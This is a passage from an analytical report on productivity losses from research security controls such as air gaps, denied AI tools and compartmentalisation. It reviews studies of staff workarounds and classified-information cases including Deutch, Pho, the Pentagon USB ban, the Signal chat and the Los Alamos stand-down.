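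Demirer and colleagues explain the gap between commits and releases with a weak-link model. Each stage of production combines what the previous stage delivered with human effort, such as reviewing, and neither can easily replace the other. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25, a low value on a scale where 0 would mean that the two inputs can't replace each other at all. If the two inputs have equal weight, and each starts at 1, their estimate gives

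Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where Y is output, X is the code arriving from the previous stage and H is human effort. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited supply raises it by only 26%, because reviewers can't keep up. Halving the human effort lowers output by 39%. The equal weights are an assumption made here for simplicity, but they show why an isolated site should look after its reviewers. Losing an AI tool that had doubled the supply of code takes output from 1.21 back to 1, a loss of 17%. A control that used up half the reviewers' time would cost more than twice as much.

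The loss from going without AI has probably grown since these data were collected. Among early adopters of Claude Code, the tool's effect on commits jumped when its developer, Anthropic, released a stronger model in November 2025. Neither study covers developers' output after April 2026. But researchers do much besides programming. If a researcher spends 40% of her time coding and AI makes coding 1.46 times as fast, she loses about 13% of her output by working without it. The loss is larger if she would also use AI to read papers or plan experiments, and much smaller if her employer can run a good model inside the isolated network.

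### Research under pathogen rules

After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the USA PATRIOT Act and a 2002 bioterrorism law restricted who could hold and handle dangerous pathogens. *Pathogen Security* recounts a warning from the scientists Casadevall and Relman that such rules could hinder work on countermeasures and so leave society more vulnerable.

Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested for such an effect in 2010 by comparing publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws. Elizabeth Casman, who led the analysis, told The Scientist (*Biosecurity laws hobble research*) that each $1 million of funding had produced an average of 17 papers on anthrax before 2002 and 3 afterwards. The university's statement (CMU Portugal, *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act have measurable impacts on scientific research*)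 reported a roughly two- to fivefold increase in the cost of such research.

The fall in papers per dollar is the largest effect in any of these studies and the hardest to attribute to security rules. The government greatly increased its spending on biodefence in the same years, and the number of papers and authors grew. New money often goes into buildings, equipment and training before it produces papers, and late entrants to a field may have weaker projects than earlier ones. Either would lower papers per dollar even without new rules. The laws may well have made research more expensive, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effect from that of the extra funding.

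The measure is useful to anyone planning a secure site because it tracks money, while the other studies track people's output. A laboratory with a generous budget can respond to a control by hiring more technicians and compliance staff, so that each scientist publishes as much as before but at a much higher cost. A study of output per scientist would find no loss in that case.

### Compartments in the Manhattan Project

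The best-known evidence on barriers between colleagues is an old argument about the Manhattan Project, the US wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who took charge of the project in September 1942, defended dividing its work into compartments in his 1962 memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*. He considered compartments the heart of security and wanted people to know only what their jobs required. He also claimed that compartments made the whole project more efficient because they made people "stick to their knitting." This argument has some merit. The project had far more interesting problems than physicists to work on them, and a chemist who thought about bomb design had less time to purify plutonium.

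Leo Szilard, the physicist who first thought of a nuclear chain reaction, told Congress after the war that dividing the work into compartments had delayed the bomb by about eighteen months. That is more than half the time between Groves's appointment to lead the Manhattan Project and the first test in July 1945. His main example was that the Americans were slow to realise they could separate enough uranium-235 for a weapon. He argued that people in different compartments each held part of the answer, and that British scientists put it together first.

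Szilard's estimate of an eighteen-month delay is weaker evidence than it sounds. It is an informed participant's guess, and he had quarrelled bitterly with Groves. The delay he described also came in 1940 and 1941, before Groves had anything to do with the project. When the Australian physicist Mark Oliphant visited Washington in August 1941 to ask why the Americans hadn't acted on the British findings, he discovered that Lyman Briggs, the chairman of the uranium committee, had put the reports in his safe without showing them to the other members. Secrecy made that possible, but a more energetic chairman under the same rules would have passed the reports on.

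Richard Feynman's recollections in his 1975 talk *Los Alamos from Below* provide a more convincing case, because they trace a danger directly to information withheld from the people who needed it. Workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, didn't know what the material was for. When the physicist Emilio Segrè visited, he saw them handling uranium in water, unaware that water lowers the amount needed to start a chain reaction. Purer material stored the same way could have caused a lethal accident. Los Alamos sent Feynman to explain the physics, and the engineers changed their designs.

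Feynman also describes young soldiers at Los Alamos who ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers meant. They had solved three problems in nine months. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, got permission for Feynman to tell them the purpose of the work, and they solved nine in the next three months, a ninefold increase in speed. But Feynman had also just taken over the group, and it had begun to run several problems through the machines at once. The soldiers came up with some of the improvements after they learned the purpose, so the explanation surely helped, but nobody can say how much of the increase came from it.

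Los Alamos as a whole was an exception to Groves's rule. Oppenheimer held a regular colloquium where scientists from any division could hear about the laboratory's main problems. Groves disliked it but gave way because the physicists insisted that they couldn't design a bomb in separate pieces. The associate director, Edward Condon, still resigned after about six weeks and gave the security policy as one of his main reasons. Security was strict in other respects, with the site fenced off on a remote mesa and censors reading the mail.

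This openness also exposed secrets to Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who was spying for the Soviet Union. In 1945 he gave Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Compartments could have limited what else he learned, but they wouldn't have kept him from the most damaging secret, because he worked on the implosion that set the bomb off. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949, and historians commonly estimate that espionage saved it a year or two.

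No comparison can settle whether compartments slowed the Manhattan Project, because there was only one. Groves's supporters can point out that it produced a bomb in under three years, and Szilard's can reply that it might have taken less time. The loss from compartments probably depends on the work. Operators at Oak Ridge could run a process for months without knowing its purpose, as long as somebody who did know had checked it for hazards. The bomb designers' problems kept changing and each solution affected the others, so restricting discussion could hinder them much more. Neither case provides a percentage that a manager could use in a budget.

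### How large the loss could be

The table shows the measured effects as losses, using the formula to convert any that were reported as gains. It leaves out the pathogen study, which measures papers per dollar, and the studies of Google and ChatGPT, which don't give a usable figure.

| Study | Change in access | Measured effect | Equivalent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniotti and colleagues | AI as US programmers actually used it | +3.6% code contributions | 3% |
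| Nagaraj and Tranchero | Secure room on campus | +18% papers in leading journals | 15% |
| Cui and colleagues | AI that completes code | +26% tasks | 21% |
| Demirer and colleagues | All three generations of AI tools | +30% releases | 23% |
| Iaria and colleagues | New research from the enemy camp cut off | −30% papers | 30% |
| He and colleagues | AI tools after months of practice | +46% pull requests | 32% |
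| Demirer and colleagues | All three generations of AI tools | +180% commits | 64% |

A reasonable planning range for the loss is about 5% to about 50% of research output. The low end applies to a laboratory that brings in outside papers every day, runs capable AI tools on its own network and puts secure terminals where people work. This avoids the two largest losses, though some friction remains. The high end applies to a laboratory that cuts its staff off from both leading outside research and AI tools. If these restrictions reduce output by 30% and 32% and act independently, the laboratory keeps 0.70 × 0.68 of its output, or 48%. Compartments could increase the loss further, but there is no measured figure for their effect. Both endpoints are judgements, so a laboratory with its own trial data should use that data instead.

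Better statistics would narrow this range only a little, because the estimate depends on what one counts as output. Demirer and colleagues' two rows describe the same generations of tools, but the loss is 23% when counting releases and 64% when counting commits. A research manager should usually prefer the measure closest to a finished result, but she still has to decide whether a paper and a working experiment count equally, and whether to count the questions that researchers stopped asking.

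The loss from a control can also shrink or grow the longer it lasts. People find substitutes, as the economists did with foreign data, so a loss in the first month may shrink by the end of the year. But skill with AI tools builds up over many months, so a team without them falls further behind as colleagues elsewhere improve. A short trial could therefore overestimate the loss from one control and underestimate the loss from another.

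Losses also differ between people under the same rules. The scientists who suffered most after 1914 were the most productive ones, who had relied on the best foreign work. If that holds in a modern laboratory, the average loss across all staff will look tolerable even though the few people who produce most of the important results are losing far more. They are also the people other employers most want to hire.

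These percentages can't simply be added to the time that staff spend on security procedures. Nagaraj and Tranchero counted finished papers, so their estimate already includes the hours that economists spent travelling to a distant room. Adding those hours would count them twice. The AI studies compare programmers who all worked in ordinary offices, so a site without AI tools has that loss as well as the 50 minutes a day in the hypothetical SCIF. If the procedures take a tenth of the day and the lack of AI tools reduces what a researcher produces in the remaining time by 23%, she keeps 0.90 × 0.77, or about 69%, of her output.

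## Predicting when staff will work around a control

These estimates assume that everyone follows the rules. A researcher who keeps only 69% of her output has a strong reason to win some of it back, and she can often do so by borrowing a colleague's login or carrying a file on a memory stick. Workarounds like these reduce both the output lost to a control and the protection it gives, so anyone planning isolation controls needs to predict them. Most of the evidence on workarounds comes from ordinary offices and hospitals, which are easier to study than secure sites.

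### How stricter rules can weaken security

For *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999), Adams and Sasse asked users about their passwords, at a time when security specialists tended to blame weak passwords on careless users. They collected 139 questionnaires, about half of them from one technology company, and interviewed 30 people there and at a construction firm. Half the questionnaire respondents wrote their passwords down, and the other half left the question blank. One employee said he wrote his down because he had to change it every month. Another said that constant changes led people to choose passwords that anyone could break in seconds.

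Adams and Sasse describe a vicious circle. When a rule takes more effort than people can spare from their jobs, they find a way around it. They then lose respect for the other rules and take less care in general. The security department notices, concludes that users are insecure by nature and introduces stricter rules, which take even more effort.

Secrecy about threats made this worse. Security staff told users as little as possible, on a need-to-know principle borrowed from the military, so users had to guess what needed protecting. They often guessed that customer databases were less sensitive than personnel files. Staff at the construction firm, who could see the threats for themselves, took exemplary care of their own passwords.

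### The compliance budget

Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. They concluded that people will spend only a limited amount of effort on security that doesn't help them do their jobs. Every control uses up some of this budget. If cᵢ is the effort that control i seems to cost an employee and B is her budget, she starts to evade controls when

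c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ > B

A new two-minute procedure can be more than a researcher will tolerate if she already puts up with ten others. She may then evade whichever control is easiest to evade, which needn't be the most burdensome one. A manager who is responsible for only one control will probably underestimate this risk.

The formula uses costs as people perceive them, which can differ a lot from the time an auditor would measure. In Steves, Chisnell and colleagues' *Authentication Diary Study* (2014), 23 NIST employees recorded each time they had to prove their identity during one day, and 22 then gave interviews. Thirteen were researchers with a background in computer science, much like the people an isolated laboratory might employ. Participants recorded an average of 23 logins and other identity checks each. A simulated web login took about 14 seconds, and if every check took that long,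 the total would be just over five minutes a day. Yet the participants complained at length, mainly about interruptions. Ten objected to computers that locked after 15 idle minutes, although they gave these logins an average frustration score of only 1.69 out of 5.

Most of these employees didn't break the rules. One knew of a five-dollar device that prevents the lock by imitating a moving mouse, but preferred not to use it. Instead, people did less work, either saving up tasks until they had enough to justify logging in or giving up on working from home in the evening. An audit that looked only for violations would have counted this as a success. Because their own employer ran the study, participants may also not have mentioned more serious workarounds.

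How long a control takes relative to the task also matters. Sasse et al., writing about the same diaries, cite an earlier finding that people won't spend a minute logging in to a system they need for only a couple of minutes. In the hypothetical SCIF day, the analyst spends about as long getting through the entrance as changing computers to look things up. But each trip through the entrance leads to a long stretch of work, while each change of computer may lead to a 30-second search. She is therefore more likely to skip the searches, especially since she can guess a fact instead of checking it but can't get around a locked door.

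Nobody can measure an employee's budget in advance, so the theory can explain either compliance or evasion after the fact. It does make one testable prediction: a heavier burden from one control should increase evasion of an unrelated one. A site could test this by introducing a new file-transfer procedure in half its teams first and counting unlocked screens in both halves.

### Shadow security

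People who evade a rule may still care about security. In *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) analysed interviews with 118 employees of a multinational company. All 118 understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 took active steps to protect it. But 53 said that security mechanisms had blocked their work, and 43 had turned to unofficial practices. One asked outside contacts to rename their files to get them past the company's filter.

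Delays in getting access were another common cause. Slow IT support led 38 participants to devise their own solutions, and 13 described people using colleagues' accounts. One new team member used other people's logins until he got his own access about four months after joining, when he was about to leave.

Kirlappos and colleagues use the term *shadow security* for the protections staff devise themselves when they think they can't follow the official policy. One employee who had no encrypted memory stick moved files on an ordinary one and then deleted them. Another 37 employees felt they had to write down passwords they rarely used, and took some care to protect the note. These measures show goodwill, but they protect only against the dangers staff have thought of. Someone who finds the stick can often recover the deleted files, and the employee sees no reason to report a problem he believes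 he has solved.

Line managers let workarounds continue because they also valued productivity. The three managers in the study had received no security training, and eight participants said that nobody acted on the concerns they reported. A security office therefore can't conclude that its controls are working just because it receives no complaints.

The interviewers didn't encourage people to confess to violations, so the true numbers may be higher. But the participants volunteered through a company newsletter, so they may have been unusually interested in security or annoyed by it. The counts show which workarounds exist but can't give a reliable rate for the whole company. Kirlappos's doctoral thesis, *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (2016), extended the work to a second large organisation, which makes it less likely that the pattern was peculiar to one employer.

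### Rules that nobody can follow

Some rules leave no practical way to comply. Koppel, Smith and colleagues (2015), in *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers and spoke to 19 IT and security specialists. One hospital required a doctor's thumbprint on each death certificate, but the scanner recognised only one doctor's thumbs, so that doctor signed them all. At another hospital, nurses had to record exactly when a patient reached the operating theatre, two minutes from the computer, but the records system rejected future times. The nurses left themselves logged in with the monitor off and came back to enter the time. Greater willingness to comply wouldn't have helped in either case. A planner can find such problems by trying each task once under the proposed rules.

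Staff could follow other rules, but doing so took too long. A dictation system logged a doctor out after five minutes, and logging back in took one minute. He estimated that this took almost an hour and a half of a 14-hour day. Staff at one hospital put Styrofoam cups over the sensors that detected when someone had left a computer. At another, the most junior member of the team had to keep pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboard.

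Koppel and colleagues call workarounds the norm but don't say how common each one is. Some of their reports came from medical discussion lists, where people are more likely to post striking stories. Clinicians also have patients waiting, so delays are much harder for them to accept than for most researchers. The hospital study supports the view that sensible people evade unworkable rules, but it doesn't show how often a laboratory should expect this to happen.

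### When ignoring a rule makes sense

Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argues that people who ignore security advice are often making the right decision. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009), he compares the effort a precaution takes with the harm it prevents. If the precaution lowers the annual chance of an attack by Δp, and an attack does harm H, the precaution is worthwhile only if

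cost < Δp × H

Suppose an attack affects 1% of users a year and each victim spends 10 hours clearing up. Spread over all users, that is six minutes a year, or about one second a day. A daily precaution that takes each user more than a second therefore wastes more time than the attack does. Security specialists tend to think about the victim's 10 hours, while users respond to the six-minute average.

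Herley was writing about ordinary internet users, whose banks refunded most of their fraud losses. An employer with valuable secrets may get a very different answer from the same calculation. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Item | Invented figure |
|---|---|
| Extra time the control takes | 6 minutes per person per day |
| Staff and working days | 200 people, 220 days a year |
| Value of staff time | $90 an hour |
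| Annual chance of a serious theft | Falls from 2% to 1% |

The control takes 4,400 hours a year, worth $396,000. If it lowers the annual chance of theft by one percentage point, it is worth having only if a theft would cost the employer more than $39.6 million. The control would prevent an expected loss of $200,000 a year if a theft would cost $20 million, and $5 million a year, more than 12 times its own cost, if a theft would cost $500 million. The break-even point depends heavily on how much the control lowers the chance of theft, which nobody knows well. If the reduction is only a tenth of a percentage point, the break-even point rises to $396 million.

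Each employee spends 22 hours a year on the control whether a theft would cost $20 million or $500 million. The employer bears almost all of the loss from a theft, so an employee has as much personal reason to evade a worthwhile control as a wasteful one. An employer can therefore use Herley's rule to help decide which controls to keep, but not to predict whether staff will obey them. If half the staff ignore this control, the other half still spend $198,000 worth of time on it, but the protection may fall by much more than half, since a thief may need only one person who ignores it.

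### Unapproved AI tools

A ban on outside AI tools gives programmers an unusually strong incentive to evade it. Surveys from ordinary workplaces show how many people already use tools their employer hasn't approved, but many of these surveys come from companies that sell AI or security products and benefit from alarming results. A more independent MIT study, covered by Fortune (2025), drew on interviews with representatives of 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders. It found that only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription to a language model, but that employees regularly used personal AI tools for work in more than 90% of companies. The second figure is a share of companies, not of employees.

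Surveys of employees give lower and more varied figures. A poll of 1,020 employees in May 2026, reported in Human Resources Director's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*, found that 76% used AI tools they had found for themselves. In a survey of 1,003 employed Americans by the news site Cybernews, reported by MarketingProfs, 59% used tools that their employer hadn't approved. *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) reports that half of workers use unapproved tools every month. A Lenovo survey of 6,000 people at large organisations, reported in Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*, found that up to a third used AI without oversight from the IT department. Much of the variation probably comes from how the surveys word the question, since an employee who uses her own chatbot account may not be breaking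 any rule if her employer hasn't set one.

People seem to evade controls partly because they have no approved alternative. In the May 2026 poll, 52% said their employer provided no AI tools or only free public ones. TechIntelPro's *Shadow AI Risks Rise* (2026) reports a survey by the security company BlackFog in which 63% thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if the employer offered no approved option. BlackFog has a commercial interest in the subject, but this result is consistent with what Kirlappos and colleagues heard about memory sticks and logins.

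Staff on an air-gapped network would probably do more of their work on a lower-security network, or describe a problem from memory to a chatbot at home. Either would be hard to detect from the isolated network's records.

### Testing the other explanations

The interview studies mostly attribute workarounds to friction, where security tasks get in the way of people's work. Security specialists often prefer other explanations. Help Net Security's *Security managers warned to address employees flouting rules* reports an older survey of 737 specialists, in which 48% were concerned about a lack of training, 48% about an unsupportive company culture and 42% about a lack of defined accountability.

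Poor training doesn't seem to be the main cause of workarounds, because most people who use them seem to know they are doing something wrong. Most of the workarounds that Kirlappos and colleagues describe came from people who seemed to know the practices were insecure. Udinmwen (2026), in *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly*, reports that two-thirds of office workers admitted to secretly using AI tools that they believed company policy forbade. Some people do misunderstand the threat, such as the participant in Adams and Sasse's study who thought a stranger would be unlikely to guess his wife's maiden name. Training can help them, but it doesn't help someone who is still waiting for an account.

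Weak deterrence is a better explanation for the hospitals, where workarounds mostly went unnoticed and unpunished. If it is right, evasion should fall when punishment becomes more likely, even if the control stays just as burdensome. Kirlappos and colleagues doubt that this would work, because a company where nearly everyone breaks some rule can't discipline them all. The secrecy in Udinmwen's report also suggests that some people respond to the threat of punishment by hiding what they do. But none of these studies tested heavy penalties, such as the prison sentences that intelligence and defence staff can face for mishandling secrets.

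If the cultural explanation is right, teams with the same controls will behave differently depending on their managers. *From culture to disobedience* argues that guidance from management can make employees more compliant or more disobedient. In the Cybernews survey, 57% said that their direct manager knew about their unapproved AI use and supported it. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* reports that 93% of executives and senior managers used unapproved AI tools themselves. Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026) describes another survey in which top executives were nearly twice as likely as frontline staff to favour speed over AI security controls. Friction could explain this if executives value their time more, but culture explains it more directly.

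The evidence best supports friction as the reason people start to evade a control, and culture helps to explain why a workaround spreads. The evidence is less independent than it looks, because Angela Sasse co-wrote the 1999 study, the compliance budget paper, the shadow security paper and the NIST report, though the hospital team reached similar conclusions separately. Nearly all of it also relies on people explaining their own behaviour, and most would rather blame a bad rule than admit to carelessness.

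An employer can look for further evidence in its own records. The table shows the pattern to expect under each explanation. These patterns are inferences from the explanations, not findings from the studies.

| Explanation | Shared logins | Exception requests | Odd file transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | Common among new staff waiting for accounts, and stop when the accounts arrive | Numerous at first, then fall if approval is slow | Rise before deadlines and when the approved route is down |
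| Weak deterrence | Common on systems that nobody monitors | Rise when checks become stricter | Move to unmonitored channels |
| Poor training | Open, and fall after a course | Rare until staff learn how to ask | Scattered mistakes with no attempt at disguise |
| Culture | Concentrated in certain teams, including their managers | Rare in those teams, even when approval is quick | The same trick throughout a team |

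Some of these signs are easy to find. An account that is active while its owner is on holiday has probably been shared, and a file whose contents don't match its extension may have been renamed to get past a filter. Exception requests are harder to interpret, because fewer requests could mean that the control has become easier to work with or that people have given up asking. The security team can tell which by checking whether shared logins and odd transfers fell at the same time.

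Staff may work around a control for several reasons at once, so an employer learns most by changing one thing at a time. It could provide new accounts within a day in some teams and announce stricter checks in others, then compare how often people share logins. It should monitor both groups in the same way, since closer monitoring finds more violations even if behaviour hasn't changed.

Reducing ordinary workarounds also makes real attacks easier to detect. A spy copying files may borrow a login and make transfers at odd hours. If 40 honest colleagues do the same because their own accounts haven't been set up yet, the security team has 41 cases to investigate.

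## Reading the workarounds found in classified organisations

People who handle state secrets risk prison for a workaround, unlike the people in the office and hospital studies. A few of their cases have become public through the courts and inspectors general, the officials who investigate US agencies from within. These records usually show what the person did and how the agency responded. The motive is harder to establish because the evidence for it is often the person's own account.

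### The CIA director's home computers

John Deutch ran the CIA from May 1995 to December 1996. Agency rules required staff to write classified documents only on computers approved for that purpose and to lock up the disks afterwards. Technicians put green labels on Deutch's unclassified machines and purple ones on those for Top Secret work. Separate machines were awkward for him because he had two offices and two homes and liked to open the same files wherever he was.

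Deutch wrote classified memos on the green-labelled machines anyway, even though he also used them to go online. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Improper Handling of Classified Information by John M. Deutch* (2000) describes how specialists recovered 42 complete classified documents and 32 fragments from his computers and memory cards, some of them Top Secret. The habit began at the Department of Defense (DoD), where he had been deputy secretary. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Allegations of Breaches of Security* (2000) describes a journal of almost 1,000 pages that contained classified information and that he reportedly carried in his shirt pocket.

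The difficulty of using approved systems explains some of these workarounds. The CIA could install a classified computer in an official's home, and Deutch's executive assistant had one, but he found it difficult and slow and got rid of it after one use. According to the CIA Office of Inspector General, that experience may have discouraged Deutch from having one.

But Deutch also told investigators that he had deliberately written his most sensitive documents on unclassified computers because he worried that CIA officials might get into the classified network at night and read them. A faster classified computer at home wouldn't have removed that worry. When the CIA suspended his security clearances, he said it had been "absolutely necessary" to work at home and while travelling, according to Government Executive's *CIA suspends former director's security clearances* (1999). That may explain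 why he needed a computer at home, but not why specialists found a classified document on the unclassified computer in his headquarters office, where he also had a classified one. He knew the danger, since he had warned Congress in 1996 about how easily outsiders could break into computer systems.

In October 1996, CIA director John Deutch wrote a Top Secret memo to the president on his home computer in front of his chief of staff and Nora Slatkin, the agency's executive director. Two months later, a security officer found classified files on that computer, and Slatkin helped run the agency's response. The inspector general concluded that she and the general counsel had delayed a proper investigation, though she denied interfering.

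The agency's security investigators never got to interview Deutch, who kept his clearances until August 1999. The Justice Department declined to prosecute him. Another senior CIA official who had done much the same was demoted one grade and lost 30 days' pay. Pentagon analysts found no evidence that anyone had stolen Deutch's files but couldn't rule it out, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Secrets Weren't Compromised in Deutch Case, Pentagon Finds*.

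### The developer who took his work home

Nghia Pho joined the National Security Agency (NSA) in 2006 as a developer in Tailored Access Operations, its hacking unit. Staff there couldn't take classified material home, so they couldn't do much of their work in the evenings. From 2010 to March 2015, Pho took Top Secret papers and files home and kept them in several places around his house. He knew he wasn't allowed to, according to the official statement reprinted by The BayNet. Government Executive's *NSA Staffer Sentenced to 5.5 Years in Prison for Taking Documents Home* (2018) reports that he had received training in handling classified information since 2006.

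At his sentencing, Pho said he had wanted to work from home and earn a promotion as he neared retirement, according to Associated Press' *Md. ex-NSA worker sentenced for taking secret documents home* (2018). The other evidence is consistent with this explanation, though a defendant has an obvious reason to offer it. He pleaded guilty to keeping the material, not to giving it to anyone, and the judge saw no proof of malicious intent, as FindLaw reports. Convenience was therefore probably one of his motives, along with ambition. The rule limited the extra hours he could work towards a promotion, so he had a reason to break it even if he had plenty of his compliance budget left.

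Nobody stopped him for about five years. Colleagues may have knowingly ignored what he was doing, but he could have continued that long just because nobody checked what he carried out of the building.

A Justice Department official quoted by UPI (2018) said that Pho had put intelligence capabilities at risk and made some of them unusable. Dark Reading's *Ex-NSA Developer Gets 5 1/2-Year Prison Sentence* (2018) reports that hackers working for the Russian state got into his personal computer and stole NSA tools after he installed what appeared to be a pirated copy of Microsoft Office. The judge sentenced Pho to five and a half years in prison. His good intentions didn't reduce the damage, because the files were as useful to the hackers as if he had sold them.

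### A ban that the Pentagon couldn't keep up

In November 2008 US Strategic Command, then responsible for defending military networks, banned USB drives and camera memory cards. A malicious program called agent.btz had been spreading through those networks by copying itself from one removable drive to the next. Washington Technology's *To USB or not to USB* (2010) quotes the Pentagon as saying that such devices let an adversary "exploit our poor personal practices." Drives containing sensitive data had also turned up for sale in Afghan markets, according to Defense One's *Encryption may end flash drives' exile for good* (2010).

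The Pentagon's ban on thumb drives made it harder to move data between computers. Wired's *Pentagon Lifts Thumb Drive Ban* (2010) reports that troops in places with slow connections depended on the drives. Garamone (2010), in *Military officials ease thumb drive, flash media bans*, writes that users had to transfer data in other ways. Dark Reading's *Defense Agencies Drop Ban On Portable Storage Devices* adds that users reportedly pushed hard for repeal.

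They got part of what they wanted after 15 months. In February 2010 Strategic Command allowed limited use of drives that the government had bought and owned. SC Media's *Military ban against USB drives partially lifted* quotes the command's deputy commander as saying this was "not a return to business as usual." The U.S. Army kept its own ban while it worked out how to bring the drives back safely. One of the command's cyber defence specialists told Wired that not much had changed and that the command lacked the support to enforce the ban indefinitely.

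Both accounts could be true. Restricting use to government-owned drives reduces the risk, because staff no longer plug in drives that have been in a home computer. But if the specialist was right, the command would have had to relax the ban whether or not the new terms were safe. Nobody published a count of people who broke the ban, so the case is evidence that the ban was hard to maintain, but not of how often staff ignored it. Planners who ban a tool that people need for their work should have an approved way to move files ready the day the ban starts.

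### Strike times on Signal

Pentagon rules forbid staff to use personal phones for official business or to send nonpublic information through messaging apps that the department hasn't approved. Exceptions are allowed only when the need is critical, the use serves the government's missions, and official channels are unavailable, impractical or unreliable. On 15 March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used his own phone to post the launch and strike times of a US attack on Houthi forces in Yemen, two to four hours before the strikes. He posted them to a 19-member group on the commercial messaging app Signal that included the vice president and, by mistake, a journalist.

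The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) found that some of the details matched an email that the military command in charge had marked Secret. Hegseth replied that he had the authority to decide what was classified and had shared an "unclassified summary." The inspector general accepted that he had this authority but concluded that he had broken the rules on phones and apps.

Hegseth may have used Signal for convenience, since a group chat reaches people in several departments at once. But the official channels weren't obviously inconvenient that day, because he was in a temporary SCIF at his home with two aides and had several secure ways to send the same information. He declined to be interviewed, so investigators couldn't ask him why he chose Signal.

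Many people accommodated Hegseth. The national security adviser had set up the group, and some of the government's most senior officials took part. At Hegseth's request, staff had also run a cable from his personal phone, which had to stay outside his secure Pentagon office, to a screen and keyboard inside. He said the setup was for non-official messages and complied with the rules. The inspector general couldn't check this because officials had removed the setup by late April.

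The strikes went ahead, and the inspector general didn't find that the messages had harmed anyone. He warned that the Houthis could have used the information to move people or counter US forces. He called the episode one instance of a department-wide problem and recommended better training for senior officials instead of any action specific to Hegseth.

Seven earlier reports by the same office provide better evidence of friction because many of the people in them, unlike Hegseth in his SCIF, had no approved channel that worked. In Romania, Air Force staff moving weapons to Ukraine sent sensitive details over personal devices, partly because the Air Force hadn't given them the equipment to use approved channels. Early in the pandemic, some people working from home used their own laptops and unauthorised video apps because parts of the department weren't ready for remote work. Regional commands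 found that the approved tools didn't meet all their needs and that foreign partners struggled to use them.

One of the seven reports, on the head of a Pentagon technology team called the Defense Digital Service, points to another motive. He regularly used an unauthorised app for official business, and four of his 11 subordinates described a perception that people used it to avoid public-records requests and record-keeping rules. Some messages in the Houthi group were automatically deleted under the chat's settings, so the Pentagon failed to keep records that the law required. The deletions don't prove that anyone chose Signal to avoid keeping records, but better official software would not stop someone who did.

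### When Los Alamos stopped work

In July 2004 staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico reported two classified computer disks missing, and the director, Peter Nanos, halted almost all work there. Investigators eventually found that someone had recorded bar codes for disks that nobody had made, according to Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *'Missing' disks at Los Alamos never existed*. The laboratory might have found this out within weeks if two employees hadn't falsified an inventory sheet to show that the disks existed, according to Associated Press' *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly*.

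GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) describes how the laboratory sorted its 384 activities by risk and restarted the safest first.

| Risk | Activities | Examples | When almost all had resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 341 | Administration, unclassified computer work | By mid-August 2004 |
| Moderate | 25 | Light laboratory work | Late August to November 2004 |
| High | 18 | Nuclear materials, removable classified disks | October 2004 to February 2005 |

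A few hazardous activities essential to the weapons programme continued throughout under special supervision, and some didn't return to normal until May 2005.

The laboratory put the cost of the shutdown at $121 million. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees it, estimated up to $370 million. The gap comes largely from how each side counted idle time. In an invented example, a unit has labour costs of $10,000 a day, and 80% of its activities restart after 20 working days and the rest after 140. The laboratory's method counts each share as idle only until it restarts, which gives $160,000 + $280,000 = $440,000. The NNSA's method counts the whole unit as idle until its last activity restarts, which gives $1.4 million. The NNSA also included support costs that the laboratory had mostly left out. GAO rejected both figures as measures of the true cost, because the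 laboratory hadn't recorded how much time people spent on the shutdown. An employer can avoid this problem by creating a separate timesheet code on the first day of a shutdown.

For most staff the interruption lasted about a month, part of which they spent on safety reviews and training. Scientists who worked with nuclear materials or classified disks waited much longer. Weapons programmes postponed some of their milestones, which left less time to analyse test data or repeat tests that gave surprising results. Almost all had caught up by the end of September 2005, according to their managers. Congress had asked GAO about costs and programmes, not morale or resignations, so the audit wasn't designed to measure how many people left.

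Some of the shutdown was justified. A laser had partly blinded a student a few weeks earlier, and the laboratory's officials said that employees had ignored procedures and attempted a cover-up in both cases. Staff then identified more than 3,400 safety and security concerns, and had to deal with over 400 of them before work could restart. They also destroyed about 15,000 classified disks and similar items, and moved the remaining 20,000 into 20 central vaults. This made the items easier to guard, but scientists may now have to go further to get a disk.

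Neither the laser nor the disks gave Los Alamos a good reason to stop administrative work in 2004. When ten disks went missing there in 2003, managers halted only some operations (*10 Missing Disks Prompt Los Alamos to Halt Some Work*, Los Angeles Times). In 2004 the director could have suspended work with lasers and removable disks, recounted the disks and let everyone else carry on. Instead the stoppage spread, and the energy secretary soon halted work with removable classified disks at all his department's sites (*Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach*, Physics Today, 2004). A reaction on this scale also gives staff a reason not to report the next missing disk.

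### Controls the NSA promised after Snowden

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor with wide access to the NSA's systems, gave journalists secret documents about the agency's surveillance. The NSA then drew up 40 measures to limit what trusted insiders could do, but it was slow to carry out many of them.

The Defense Department's inspector general examined seven NSA security measures and reported in August 2016 that the agency had carried out four, some only partly. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) lists the four, including two-stage logins and two-person access controls. The agency had also failed to secure its server racks consistently, according to Government Executive (2017). The Federal Times quotes the inspector general's conclusion that the effort "did not fully meet the intent" of reducing the risk from insiders.

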